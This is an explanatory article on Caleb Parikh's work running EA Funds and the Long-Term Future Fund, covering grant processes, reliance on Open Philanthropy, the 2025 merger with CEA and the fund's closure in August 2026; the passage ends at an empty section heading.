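# Caleb Parikh: work at EA Funds and the Long-Term Future Fund

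## Parikh's career and the organisation they came to lead

Caleb Parikh is a grantmaker in effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good with their resources. In 2022 Parikh became head of EA Funds, which collects donations and distributes them as grants. Parikh also helped run its Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), an early funder of small AI safety projects. By April 2025 Parikh had evaluated more than $34 million of applications to the LTFF, according to the ARM Fund, a related fund for AI risk whose team also included Parikh. Most of their grants went to technical safety research or to building up the field.

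### How a grant passes through EA Funds

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's conferences and its public discussion site, the EA Forum, founded EA Funds in 2017. The launch post, *Introducing the EA Funds*, expressed the hope that the movement's members could work like "a people's foundation", in which donors who have little influence alone might together have the sort of influence that the Gates Foundation has.

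Donors pick a fund and let the people who run it choose the projects. For most of Parikh's time there were four funds: the Animal Welfare Fund, the Global Health and Development Fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund (for projects that support the movement itself) and the LTFF (for reducing catastrophic risks, in practice mostly from AI). The *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) replaced the LTFF as one of the four in August 2026.

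Individuals and charities can apply to EA Funds for grants of $1,000 to $500,000, and EA Funds says the application form takes less than an hour. In late 2024, for example, the Center for Responsible Seafood received $117,000 for research and a pilot programme on more humane slaughter at Indian shrimp farms, and the podcast Hear This Idea received $6,196.87 to continue.

Fund managers, most of whom work part-time alongside a job in the field they fund, then evaluate the applications. One undated EA Funds team page lists managers who worked at LessWrong (a discussion site), METR (which tests AI models for dangerous abilities) and the Center for AI Policy, while staff of the charity evaluator GiveWell ran the global health fund. EA Funds justifies this arrangement in *About Effective Altruism Funds* by arguing that a single donor would struggle to investigate a young project, whereas a specialist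 can compare many and consider what other funders are likely to do. Applicants also save the time they would have spent approaching donors one by one.

The managers rank projects by expected value, meaning the size of the benefit multiplied by the chance of getting it. In EA Funds' example, a 1% chance of $100,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000 are both worth $1,000 on average. Managers who choose this way will fund many projects that fail, and EA Funds warns donors about this before they give.

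Formally, the managers only recommend grants. EA Funds had no legal existence of its own, so a parent charity checked and paid each grant. Until 2025 the parent was Effective Ventures, a pair of affiliated charities in Britain and the United States that also housed CEA and about a dozen other projects. Its trustees required each grant to have a clear tie to the charity's legal purposes, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023). Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest funder in effective altruism. By spring 2025 it was contributing to EA Funds' running costs but funding none of its grants, after the two organisations distanced themselves from each other in 2023.

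### Earlier work and the 2022 succession

The main public account of Parikh's earlier career is the two-line biography on their EA Forum profile, calebp. Before EA Funds, Parikh worked as a contractor for CEA on "improving epistemics in the EA community", meaning how its members form and test their beliefs. They were also a research assistant at the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, and worked on community building and global health policy. Parikh gives no dates for any of this work and names no employer for the community building or health policy. Both CEA and the institute had ties to EA Funds through Effective Ventures, which was the legal parent of EA Funds and CEA and shared office space with the institute.

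Parikh succeeded Jonas Vollmer. Neither seems to have announced the change, so its date has to be inferred. Vollmer was still executive director when EA Funds advertised for staff in an undated notice, which must come from the very end of 2021 or later because it gives a donation total for 2021. In the notice, the team said it was "open to finding a new Executive Director" because Vollmer might do more good starting projects to find talented people. Vollmer later helped set up one such project, the Atlas Fellowship for exceptional students, which joined Effective Ventures in the accounting year that ended on 30 June 2022. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* (2022) lists "finding a new project lead", the title Parikh later held, as one of EA Funds' objectives in that year.

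The other end of the range comes from Parikh's own posts. The dated list under calebp begins with a notice of 23 May 2022 about EA Funds' donation platform. Its listed author is Luke Freeman of Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. But the list also includes posts that Parikh seems only to have co-written, so Parikh was probably already acting for EA Funds by then. On 18 October Parikh announced a new grants database under their own name. Parikh first stated outright "I run EA Funds" in an undated forum reply written after the crypto exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's biggest donors, collapsed in November 2022.

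So the handover happened between the end of 2021 and the aftermath of FTX's collapse. It very likely happened by October 2022, and the first half of that year seems the best guess.

### The job Parikh took on

According to Vollmer's notice, EA Funds meant to become the world's leading website for effective giving and wanted systems that could handle 100,000 donations a year, worth $100 million. It never created any of the posts in the notice, and by the time Parikh was in charge it had given up almost all its work with donors. Giving What We Can (2022) explained that the two organisations had been restructuring since late 2021. Giving What We Can took over the donation platform, the donor lottery and the other fundraising work, while EA Funds kept the four funds and began redesigning its home page for applicants.

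This left Parikh with a narrower organisation, but it still met its target of making more than $20 million in grants in the year to June 2022. According to Parikh's August 2023 post *EA Funds organisational update*, it moved more than $35 million in calendar year 2022.

Now that donors were giving through another organisation's website, it mattered more that they could see where the money went, and the public grants database was meant to help with that. Parikh announced it in October 2022, but Effective Ventures listed its launch among the achievements of the year to June, so it may have been running for some months by then. Entries on the EA Funds site give the recipient, the sum, the quarter and a line on the purpose, so readers can see what a fund pays for but not why the managers chose it.

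The project lead at EA Funds is responsible for the whole organisation, while each fund has its own chair. In the reply about FTX, Parikh wrote that they ran EA Funds, which included the EA Infrastructure Fund, but that Max Daniel chaired that fund. The reply also shows that Parikh was directly involved in daily operations. Parikh wrote that payments and decisions were slower than usual, especially for large grants, and asked anyone who needed a decision within two weeks to email them directly, with "URGENT" in the subject line and the latest date by which a decision would still be useful.

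EA Funds planned to expand this small management team. For the year to June 2024, Effective Ventures listed plans to hire full-time chairs for the LTFF and the Animal Welfare Fund and a part-time chair for the EA Infrastructure Fund. It also hoped to attract more small donors, as well as people able to give between $80,000 and $5 million a year. Only the Animal Welfare Fund seems to have gained lasting full-time leadership as a result. Vollmer's notice had listed two full-time staff and 16 part-time fund managers, and in the spring of 2025 EA Funds still had two full-time employees.

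### The merger with CEA

Those two employees could run EA Funds because Effective Ventures did much of the legal and financial work. In November 2023 its trustees decided to turn every project it housed into an independent organisation and then wind down the charity in 2025 or later. EA Funds would have to become a separate charity or join another one.

EA Funds joined CEA. Parikh announced the decision in April 2025 in *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, together with CEA's chief executive, Zach Robinson, and its chief of staff. The target date was 1 July. CEA had run EA Funds as part of the same project until 2020. The two separated so that each could focus on fewer things, and partly to avoid repeating operational and communications mistakes that CEA had made with the funds.

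Much of the announcement is about strategy. CEA wanted to enlarge the movement, improve its reputation and find it a wider range of funders, and an arm that raised money and made grants would help with all three. A footnote gives the more convincing reason. EA Funds had a turnover of at least ten million a year and made grants across borders under complicated rules, but had "unusually little operational expertise". CEA was already building a team for that work, and leaving Effective Ventures together meant setting up one group of legal entities instead of two. The strategic gains were only hopes, but EA Funds already had a staffing problem, which it would have had to solve from scratch as an independent organisation while still paying its grantees.

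Parikh and two colleagues acknowledged that the merger had downsides. It would take up CEA's attention, because the same few people were handling both the merger and the exit from Effective Ventures, and EA Funds would still need their time afterwards. The harder problem was concentration of power. CEA runs groups, events and a forum, and the EA Infrastructure Fund may get applications from people who want to do similar things differently. The merger could make it harder for these rivals to find money, at a time when CEA was also saying that the movement needed more sources of funding. The three conceded that grantmakers inside CEA might favour CEA's interests in a way "we cannot entirely eliminate or correct for".

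They offered some protections. Money given to a fund would stay with that fund, the fund managers would keep making the recommendations, and no grant would cover CEA's own operating costs. CEA would take over the legal checks. These rules usefully limit where the money can go, but they don't address the worry about a grantmaker's judgement. On that, the announcement offered only good intentions and a welcome for competing funders. It also promised donors that CEA would consider renaming a fund if its staff or methods changed sharply. This promise soon mattered, and the three thought such a change was most likely to happen with the LTFF.

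The merger's first effect on applicants was a delay. EA Funds continued to accept and evaluate applications, but Effective Ventures and CEA stopped processing new grant recommendations from 1 June to 31 July 2025. Anyone who applied after 9 May could expect to wait until at least August for processing, and successful applicants caught by the pause would not be paid until then. Many of the funds' applicants were individuals, and a two-month wait is harder for someone between salaries than for a charity with reserves.

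### After the merger

In June 2025 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) began looking for a new head of EA Funds. *CEA is hiring for a Director of EA Funds* put EA Funds' grants at $10 million to $20 million a year, well below the 2022 figure, and asked for someone who could increase them more than tenfold. The director would report to Robinson, set the strategy, manage the people in charge of each fund and personally evaluate applications until the team had grown. The job again included fundraising, most of which EA Funds had handed off three years earlier. The existing leadership would carry on while CEA recruited.

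Loïc Watine started as director in January 2026 and planned to find every fund a full-time leader, while keeping part-time managers for their expertise. The model was the Animal Welfare Fund, which in a little over a year under a full-time leader had increased its annual fundraising from roughly $3 million to $10 million. With nobody working full-time on a fund, some applicants had waited too long for an answer and fundraising had suffered. This is a criticism of the structure Parikh had worked within, and it is close to what EA Funds had itself set out to fix in 2023.

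Parikh's time as head therefore most likely ended in January 2026, although they do not appear to have announced it publicly. Their online profiles do not help to date the change. Their forum biography still read "I currently lead EA funds" in March 2026, two months after Watine's arrival, and their profile on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, includes the undated statement "I run EA Funds".

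Parikh remained a manager of the LTFF until August 2026, when its managers stepped back and closed it. In the announcement, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh wrote that they planned to advise the Transformative AI Fund, which Lowe Lundin leads. They also expected to take part in the first round of Lightcone Commons, a platform started by fellow LTFF manager Oliver Habryka where several funders share a pool of evaluators. Parikh wrote that they and the other managers had more valuable things to do than direct grantmaking, but named only one such project, Habryka's.

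## Money, independence and the purpose of the EA Infrastructure Fund

FTX's collapse in November 2022 brought down the FTX Future Fund, which had become a major source of grants for projects meant to improve the long-term future. Payments from EA Funds soon slowed too. High Impact Engineers had a grant approved in September, but then learned that Effective Ventures had paused payments. It later signed a grant agreement, then learned of another delay. Donors on the EA Forum worried that FTX's creditors might reclaim money FTX had given to Effective Ventures. Giving What We Can, also part of Effective Ventures, replied that the legal entities would be solvent even without FTX's money.

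Posting as calebp, Parikh offered to help applicants with urgent cases and suggested that they also try Open Philanthropy, which had a programme for grantees affected by the Future Fund's collapse. EA Funds depended on Open Philanthropy for funding.

### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Parikh described EA Funds' dependence on Open Philanthropy in the August 2023 update that announced their separation. Over the previous year, Open Philanthropy had paid EA Funds' whole operations budget and a substantial part of the budgets of the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) and the LTFF. A single Open Philanthropy grant gave the EAIF $4,929,000 to distribute. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022, according to EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023), a report on the LTFF's grants.

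The two organisations also shared people. Asya Bergal became chair of the LTFF in February 2021 and joined Open Philanthropy two months later. Max Daniel, who chaired the EAIF, joined Open Philanthropy in November 2022. Claire Zabel supervised both of them there. She also sat on the board of Effective Ventures in Britain and regularly met Parikh, who ran EA Funds, to advise on its strategy and daily problems.

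Parikh noted that Open Philanthropy attached few restrictions to its grants and, as an organisation, saw little of what the funds did. But it could still influence decisions. Parikh had spoken several times with fund managers who wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than Parikh, or even Open Philanthropy's own grantmaker for EA Funds, thought necessary.

Open Philanthropy staff proposed the separation earlier in 2023. Daniel was to step down on 2 August and Bergal in October, and Parikh would meet a board member who did not work at Open Philanthropy. EA Funds would be "unlikely" to let anyone chair a fund while working at Open Philanthropy in future. Parikh added that this was not a strong commitment, and it did not cover ordinary fund managers.

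Instead of making a fixed grant, Open Philanthropy would match donations to the EAIF and the LTFF, adding $2 to every $1 for six months, up to $3.5 million per fund. Zabel said the aim was to amplify the judgement of donors outside Open Philanthropy, and that nobody should take the match as a strong endorsement of the funds. The match therefore excluded anyone who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year in total, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field. Zabel thought that matching these donors might only make the funds more dependent on the movement's existing major funders.

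This gave other donors more say over how much the funds received, but it did not immediately reduce their reliance on Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy would still provide two-thirds of every matched sum, a larger share than it had supplied to the LTFF in 2022.

Parikh hoped that small projects would rely less on a single funder, that people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy, and that EA Funds could back work that Open Philanthropy found less promising. Each organisation would also be less exposed to the other's mistakes. Parikh expected more immediate drawbacks: both funds would turn away good projects for lack of money, and the chairs would be hard to replace because few people had grantmaking experience and those who did had other options. EA Funds would also have to learn to raise money. In reply to a commenter, EA Funds estimated that it spent about 100 times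 as long evaluating and comparing grants as it did fundraising.

### The size of the gap

Parikh estimated that the LTFF could spend $1 million a month on projects above its funding bar, the expected value a project must reach to get money. If recent trends continued, donors would give about $120,000 a month and the match would add $240,000. That total of $360,000 would leave $640,000 of worthwhile projects unfunded each month. Since each extra dollar from a donor would bring in two more, about $213,000 in further monthly donations would close the gap. The same calculation for the EAIF gave a similar gap, although the EAIF started with fewer donations.

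| Per month | LTFF | EAIF |
|---|---|---|
| Amount the fund could spend well | $1,000,000 | $800,000 |
| Expected donations | $120,000 | $67,000 |
| Donations plus match | $360,000 | $200,000 |
| Unfunded projects | $640,000 | $600,000 |
| Extra donations needed | $213,000 | $200,000 |

The LTFF figure does not account for the cap on the match. To have $6 million over six months, the fund would need $2 million from donors and $4 million from Open Philanthropy, which had promised at most $3.5 million. With the cap, donors would have to give $2.5 million, which is nearly $300,000 a month more than Parikh expected. The EAIF's sum is just under the cap.

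Donations came in quickly at first. Linchuan Zhang, who handled EA Funds' public communications, wrote on 13 September that the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million and the EAIF about $500,000 before matching, including firm promises (Linch, 2023). By 21 December the LTFF had used all its matching funds, but the EAIF had used only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million, and Zhang did not expect it to claim the rest before the deadline.

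*March 2024*, a report on the EAIF's grants by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), put the matched donations at about $1 million. Open Philanthropy therefore added about $2 million, leaving about $1.5 million of its offer unused. Donors gave more than twice the $402,000 that Parikh had expected over the six months, but well below the $1.6 million needed to close the gap.

In hindsight the EAIF's gap looks overstated. The fund had recommended $11.3 million of grants in 2022, which fits an estimate of $800,000 a month, but it had already slowed by early 2023. *June 2023*, an earlier grants report (Barnes and Zhang, 2023), gave a total of about $2.1 million for 2023 up to early June, or roughly $400,000 a month. Over the nine and a half months to March 2024 the fund paid out only $1.4 million, and it ended the period with $2.3 million in reserve, enough for more than a year at that pace.

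Some of this was caution, since a fund that expects to run short of money will raise its bar for grants. Excluding applications it rejected without a full evaluation, the EAIF approved 51% in 2022, 43% in early 2023 and 28% in the period to March 2024. But money was plainly no longer the main limit by November 2024, when the EA Infrastructure Fund (2024) announced that it had $3.3 million available and that more donations would not change its immediate decisions. It had mostly waited for applications rather than seeking out projects. By May 2025 money was somewhat tighter again, though the fund had raised its bar only slightly.

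The match also left open who would pay EA Funds' running costs, which were about $700,000 a year and included Parikh's salary and fees to Effective Ventures. When a commenter asked, EA Funds replied that it wasn't sure, but might raise the money separately, charge the individual funds or ask a few private donors. Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the foundation Good Ventures, kept paying. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting and Operations Support (December 2023)* (2023) records $5,026,513 for running costs and for the two funds to regrant, a sum that probably includes much of the match. Good Ventures' *EA Funds — Operating Expenses (2025)* (2025) records another $602,000 in January 2025, mainly for the salaries of staff who handled operations and grant logistics.

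### Complaints about friends and perspectives

The sharpest criticism in the comments on the EA Funds update came from a longtime donor, who wrote that the EAIF and the LTFF looked like a "slush fund" from which Open Philanthropy and Effective Ventures paid their friends. The donor later conceded that this impression might be out of date or unfair to the LTFF, but still thought the movement favoured people who shared its values over outside experts. The donor cited pandemic research, a field they knew, and argued that EA Funds had no proper system for preventing conflicts of interest.

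EA Funds' side asked for examples of bad grants. The donor would discuss particular LTFF grants only in private, but did object to the EAIF paying students to run university groups, saying volunteers could do it just as well. One reply was that student organisers are mostly too young and unknown to be friends with anyone influential. Another was that the EAIF had stopped funding university groups, although groups with paid organisers did seem to achieve more, possibly because stronger groups are more likely to get them.

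None of this shows that a manager favoured a friend. A fund can also become insular for a more ordinary reason, which one of the EAIF's grantmakers described a few months later in a question session that *EA Infrastructure Fund Ask Us Anything (January 2024)* (Barnes, 2024) introduced. Applicants from inside the community, or with recognisable credentials, take much less time to evaluate than strangers do. The grantmaker thought that too much insularity would probably harm the community and found the balance hard to strike. The fund's managers were mostly part-time, so it had an obvious reason to prefer the quicker evaluation.

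The separation could do little about this, since a new chair would face the same pressure. The fund did disclose at least one close tie. Zhang worked for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, when the EAIF approved three grants to it. According to the fund's report on those grants, Zhang took no part in the decisions.

Another commenter asked how EA Funds would increase the "diversity of perspectives" that Parikh had listed first among the benefits. Parikh replied that there was no explicit plan to do so. EA Funds would fund whatever its own managers, who already disagreed with one another, thought most cost-effective, without deliberately opposing Open Philanthropy's views. When hiring, Parikh would look mainly for grantmaking skill and good reasoning, but would also consider the range of views. The commenter objected that putting diversity at the top of the list was then a little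 misleading. Parikh agreed that this was fair, withdrew the statement that there was no plan and promised a fuller answer.

The concession was only partial, because removing the statement did not create a plan. Parikh's original answer was still reasonable. Two funders who judge independently will sometimes disagree, and an applicant rejected by one can try the other. But this depends on the second funder having its own money and a clear idea of its purpose, and the EAIF did not have a clear enough idea of its purpose.

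### Parikh as interim chair

After Daniel left, Parikh became interim chair of the EAIF in August 2023 and was still listed in that role in the May 2024 grants report. The EA Infrastructure Fund's *What do Marginal Grants at EAIF Look Like?*, from October 2023, mentioned a plan to hire a chair, probably after EA Funds had found one for the LTFF. That hire does not seem to have happened. In November 2025, Besceli (2025) named Harri Besceli and Jamie Harris as the EAIF's current managers, so Parikh had given up the role by then. The exact date does not appear to be public.

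The published reports credit Parikh with few individual grants. The report for January 2022 to June 2023, before Parikh became interim chair, lists Daniel, Michelle Hutchinson and Tom Barnes as the investigators of its highlighted grants, and Parikh only as a contributor to the writing. In the report to March 2024, Parikh was the primary investigator of one highlighted grant, by far the largest, which gave Rethink Priorities $168,000 to improve a model that compares the cost-effectiveness of work on different causes.

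The managers admired the project's ambition and knew of no public model as broad, but some thought its default values too conservative or poorly justified. They considered the project unlikely to succeed, since large funders often decide for reasons that no model captures, but very valuable if it did. To stay enthusiastic about renewing the grant, they would want to see sound methods, useful improvements and signs that the model might influence major funders. When the report came out, the fund had approved the grant but not yet paid it.

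### "Principles-first" effective altruism

The Rethink Priorities grant fitted a new strategy for the EAIF. In December 2023 EA Funds published a plan to focus the fund on "principles-first" effective altruism, which Zhang had adapted from an internal memo by Parikh. This means work that starts from the movement's general principles and leaves open which cause deserves the most effort. Those principles are that everyone's welfare counts impartially, that helping more people matters more, and that altruists should be ambitious.

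The fund's scope covered research that helps people choose between causes, communities built around these principles, and infrastructure to support both, especially tools that help people reason well. It would be less inclined to pay for movement building or infrastructure devoted to a single cause, such as a group that recruits only for AI safety.

The fund wanted a more "conceptually crisp" strategy. Its reasons for past grants were harder to generalise than the LTFF's, so donors found it hard to predict what a new donation would fund. The focus also gave the EAIF a different role from Open Philanthropy, which was funding community building for particular causes. One account from the fund's side described the change as a matter of comparative advantage, but predicted that the principles-first share of the movement's funding would still fall because Open Philanthropy was so much larger.

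One questioner in the January 2024 session liked the idea but doubted that the fund would find enough to support. They had looked through the past year's grants and found none that seemed likely to help the movement notice what it should be working on. The reply was that this premise was roughly right. Such work can lead to unpopular conclusions, achieves little unless people with resources act on it, and may take years to show results. The fund would probably have to solicit projects, and its thinking about how to do so was still at an early stage.

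The fund's priorities lend some support to that doubt. In October 2023, the EA Infrastructure Fund published invented but realistic examples of what it might fund at different budget levels. A $25,000 podcast grant was worth making even if the fund raised only $100,000 in six months. Spending $500,000 on an organisation researching how to choose between causes appeared only at the $10 million level, which the fund considered unlikely. Two months later, this kind of research was central to its strategy.

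Zhang had a different worry, about an EAIF grant of $6,050 towards a break from teaching so that the philosopher Richard Chappell could write about effective altruism and do related research. Zhang thought the benefits of such work would be diffuse and hard to track, so neither the managers nor donors could easily tell whether the grant had been a good one. This weakens the case for the plan considerably, because donors might find it easier to understand what the fund was for but harder to see whether it was succeeding. The EAIF also had no formal process for evaluating its grants afterwards.

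The fund adopted the new scope but applied it loosely. In late 2024 Jamie Harris invited applications under the same three headings and told applicants they did not need to be fully "principles first" themselves. Recent grants included rationality workshops for Dutch effective altruists and a tool for practising forecasting.

The plan's effect on spending is hard to detect. Community building for a particular cause or career path received 6% of the EAIF's money in 2024, according to Besceli. A roughly comparable category received about 23% in the period to March 2024, but three-quarters of that was a single grant of $233,000 for career advice and community building among British civil servants. Without that grant the share was about 7%, so the drop is weak evidence that the plan worked. Research on all subjects received 18% in 2024, less than ordinary effective altruism groups did.

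The strategy settled the fund's purpose only briefly. In spring 2026 EA Funds, by then part of CEA, advertised for a full-time head of the EAIF and said the fund's focus was "an open question".

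## How the Long-Term Future Fund chose grants, and why it closed

The separation from Open Philanthropy was also why the LTFF's chair, Asya Bergal, planned to step down in October 2023. Early that month, Linchuan Zhang, Parikh and Bergal advertised for a full-time successor, at $120,000 to $240,000 a year, in *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair* (Linch, calebp and abergal 2023). They planned to interview about 30 candidates and give them paid test tasks, then offer one a three-month trial. By 21 November they had evaluated a first batch of applications, but they do not seem to have announced an appointment.

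The chair position almost certainly stayed empty. Manifund's *Long-Term Future Fund* page still described the fund in 2026 as "temporarily managed by Caleb Parikh" while it was hiring a chair. EA Funds listed the search among its "resolved or inactive" hiring rounds, which could mean that it hired someone or that it gave up. In December 2025 Ryan Carey, a forum user, guessed that it had given up and asked for an update beneath *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair*, but nobody appears to have answered. Parikh was still head of the fund in August 2026, when Oliver Habryka (2026) introduced the platform Lightcone Commons in a post of the same name.

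Parikh's temporary job therefore lasted almost three years. For at least part of that time, they seem to have run EA Funds, the LTFF and the EAIF at once.

### How the managers judged an application

When Bergal joined the LTFF in June 2020, it took applications in three rounds a year, with about 50 in each. As chair, Bergal let people apply at any time. This created far more work for the fund, but Bergal thought it had probably helped a great deal by bringing in projects that other funders missed.

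| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
| Share funded | 16% | 30% |
| Total paid | $1.3 million | $9.1 million |

Each application went to one manager, the primary investigator, who read it, looked at the applicant's earlier work, wrote notes and gave a provisional score. Other managers could then read the notes and vote, and could argue about controversial cases at a weekly meeting. Linch and colleagues described these steps in an imaginary day in the life of the new chair, but admitted that they were assuming "a more competent LTFF than currently exists". In practice, only one manager and Bergal looked at most applications. Bergal thought the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

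Zhang and Parikh explained in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) that the funding bar would be lower when the fund had more money, so a good score didn't guarantee a grant. With only $100,000 for six months, the fund might still spend $40,000 on a four-month fellowship for a vital senior contractor at a leading AI safety institution. They didn't consider this budget realistic, since many of the managers would probably quit and the rest might do more good by sending applicants to other funders.

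The fund had already raised its bar for grants that spring. While its managers were unsure how much money would come in, they held back roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that would otherwise have qualified, according to *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023).

### Two applications that just missed

By November 2023 the fund had a better idea of its income, and Parikh and Zhang published ten examples of applications it had narrowly turned down for lack of money. They invented the details to protect the applicants, but based each example on one to three real applications. Together, the ten projects would have cost $467,000.

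One applicant wanted $50,000 for nine months of independent research on knowledge in language models and on lie detectors for them. The applicant had two workshop papers, one of which had come in the top three in a competition at a leading machine-learning conference. The LTFF had given the applicant a smaller grant before, which had gone fairly well. The only reservation Parikh and Zhang mentioned was that the results had not been in the top 5% of what the fund's grantees had produced the previous year.

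Another applicant wanted $40,000 to spend six months on AI policy and lobbying in Washington. They planned to talk to more than 50 people in the field, apply for several jobs and help make a US law on the most advanced AI more likely. They had some experience in AI policy and a strong commitment to effective altruism. The likely weaknesses, though Parikh and Zhang did not label them as such, are that the applicant had less than three years of professional experience and only an undergraduate degree, and that much of the benefit depended on someone later hiring them.

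Neither project sounds bad, and Parikh and Zhang published them to show donors what more money would fund. Someone replied in the comments that grants just above the bar looked much the same in quality. For applicants near the bar, then, the result may have depended as much on the fund's income that month as on their application.

A commenter asked whether the fund could save some of these projects by offering less money. The fund offered less fairly often, but many applicants had other options that made a 20% cut unattractive. It reportedly aimed to pay new grantees about 70% of what they could probably earn in industry, so a 20% cut would leave them with about 56%.

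Parikh was not certain that the LTFF should fund such small projects. In a footnote they wrote that they were seriously considering a four-month investigation into what established organisations would do with extra money. Grants to those organisations would also take much less work to evaluate per dollar. The fund continued to focus on small grants.

*The Grant Decision Boundary*, a later post in the same series, covered narrow acceptances as well as rejections. According to the post, more donations would pay for projects of similar or slightly lower quality. In December 2025, Carey also asked whether the LTFF had really granted only $750,000 that year, as the website seemed to show. The true figure may be higher, because Bergal had stopped requiring every grantee to accept public reporting.

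### The trouble with part-time managers

Most LTFF managers worked on the fund for between three and ten hours a week, and Bergal suspected that their hours were falling. From January 2022 to April 2023, half of applicants had an answer within 29 days, but the average over the fund's history was 54 days because some people waited so long. Bergal accepted a fair share of the blame. Managers with another main job and no real boss at the fund could not easily promise regular hours. Taking applications all year round made this worse, because they could no longer set aside a few busy weeks for each round.

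The obvious remedy was to hire more managers. But Bergal had never been sure that people doing good research or running good organisations should also take on grantmaking, and admitted not being very persuasive when trying to recruit them.

Rebecca Kagan, also a former manager, thought the fund should hire people with more time and less expertise. The managers had little time, training or support but "a fair amount of power". Kagan thought the time pressure favoured applicants the fund already knew and worked against ambitious new organisations. Kagan had left because of work on the Effective Ventures board after FTX collapsed, and had not returned, partly out of scepticism about a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision.

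This is a more serious complaint than slowness, because it suggests that lack of time affected which projects got money. Kagan gave no figures, so it is only one insider's impression, but it fits an EAIF grantmaker's comment that familiar applicants were quicker to evaluate. If true, it would also undermine one of the LTFF's main attractions, an application form open to people with no connections.

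Parikh agreed with much of this in 2023. In an advertisement they co-wrote for a chair, they conceded that relying entirely on part-time managers made it hard to plan or move quickly, and that the fund rarely had time to give detailed feedback. They also listed basic questions on which the managers disagreed, such as how far to concentrate on AI and whether to be more openly hostile to the interests of the big AI companies. They hoped a full-time chair would settle these questions.

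### Why the LTFF closed

Parikh, posting as calebp, announced the closure on 11 August 2026. The forum's *Transformative AI Fund* page lists the same date and time for Lowe Lundin's post launching the replacement. The LTFF had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million.

The LTFF was already due for an overhaul. Earlier in 2026, CEA had advertised for someone to lead a "new version" of it, with a new strategy and probably a new name, in *Head of the Long-Term Future Fund*. Loïc Watine, the new director of EA Funds, repeated the plan that April in *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement*. The post was later changed to describe a search for someone to lead "GCR-related grantmaking" (GCR means global catastrophic risks), and it did not mention that person taking over the LTFF. So the fund as Parikh's team had run it would probably have ended in 2026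 even if they had wanted to stay.

In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh explained that the new team would not take over the LTFF's name because the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, whom donors had trusted with their money. An entirely different team under the same name would start with a reputation it had not earned. This reasoning seems right, and Giving What We Can took a similar approach. It had evaluated and recommended the LTFF, but decided that its evaluation could not carry over to the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF), which it plans to assess in early 2027.

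Parikh gave their own reasons for leaving, which the other managers did not necessarily share. The first was that competing funders had arrived. Few organisations were funding AI safety in 2017. By 2026, several others were making many grants for technical research, career changes, policy and building up the field, and new funders were preparing to give away billions of dollars from employees of AI companies.

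That makes the LTFF less essential to applicants, but small donors had fewer funds to give to. Giving What We Can had relied on two funds for reducing catastrophic risks, the LTFF and one run by another grantmaker, Longview Philanthropy. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) explained that both were closing. Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements, and only one was ready for an evaluation that year.

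Parikh also found CEA poorly suited to some of the grants they liked best, including grants to individuals and for-profit companies, and for work close to policy and advocacy. Such grants took a lot of staff time and exposed CEA to legal or reputational risk, and Parikh noticed that they were starting to consider only what CEA could easily handle. Parikh thought CEA's trade-off was reasonable but didn't want to make it themselves.

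Some of this friction predated the merger. In 2023 Zhang complained that lawyers at Effective Ventures, then the parent charity, reviewed all of Zhang's major posts for EA Funds. Zhang also called the legal risk of sharing a parent charity with other projects "quite frustrating". TAIF will face the same kind of problem because grants like these are still within its scope, but CEA is working on faster ways to process them.

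### Full-time or part-time?

Parikh's other main reason was their view that good grantmaking depends on noticing important things that others are overlooking and acting on them quickly. They argued that this would do more than extra hours of evaluation to help the field spend its new billions well. Full-time grantmakers are badly placed to notice and act on such things because they spend little time building organisations or doing technical work, and without years of earlier experience they rarely know an area well enough to back an unpopular idea. Their commitments to the people they already fund also make it harder to change course. The LTFF had therefore relied on people who spent most of their week doing the kind of work it funded.

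Watine had drawn almost the opposite lesson in April. He thought each fund needed a full-time leader to develop a strategy, win donors' trust, find good applicants and explain its decisions, and that without one "important things slip". He cited the Animal Welfare Fund, whose income had roughly tripled under full-time leadership.

That is good evidence about fundraising, but it doesn't show that the Animal Welfare Fund now chooses better projects. Parikh's evidence is not much stronger. The LTFF's part-time managers made some celebrated early grants, including one to MATS, which is now a leading mentorship programme for AI safety researchers. But nobody knows what full-time managers would have done with the same applications.

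Parikh and Watine may disagree less than they appear to. Parikh accepted that a fund inside CEA benefits from dedicated staff, particularly for getting through small grants and working with the operations team. Watine still wanted to keep part-time managers. A full-time head who regularly consults working researchers would address most of their concerns.

TAIF is closer to Watine's model. Lundin is its full-time head, and most of his relevant background is in running grant programmes and organisations. He was hiring a full-time associate who would spend more than 80% of their time on grants. The fund accepts applications all year, and its grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000, according to its *Transformative AI Fund* page. It plans to publish quarterly reports on what it funds and why. Lundin prioritised fast replies but declined to promise a response time until the team was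 confident it could meet one.

He also disagreed with Parikh about what the field lacks. He thinks it needs more organisations that can use the coming money, and that many large funders don't bother with the first $25,000 that gets an organisation started. If he is right, someone still needs to fill the LTFF's old niche, even though big funders have arrived.

### What happened to the remaining money

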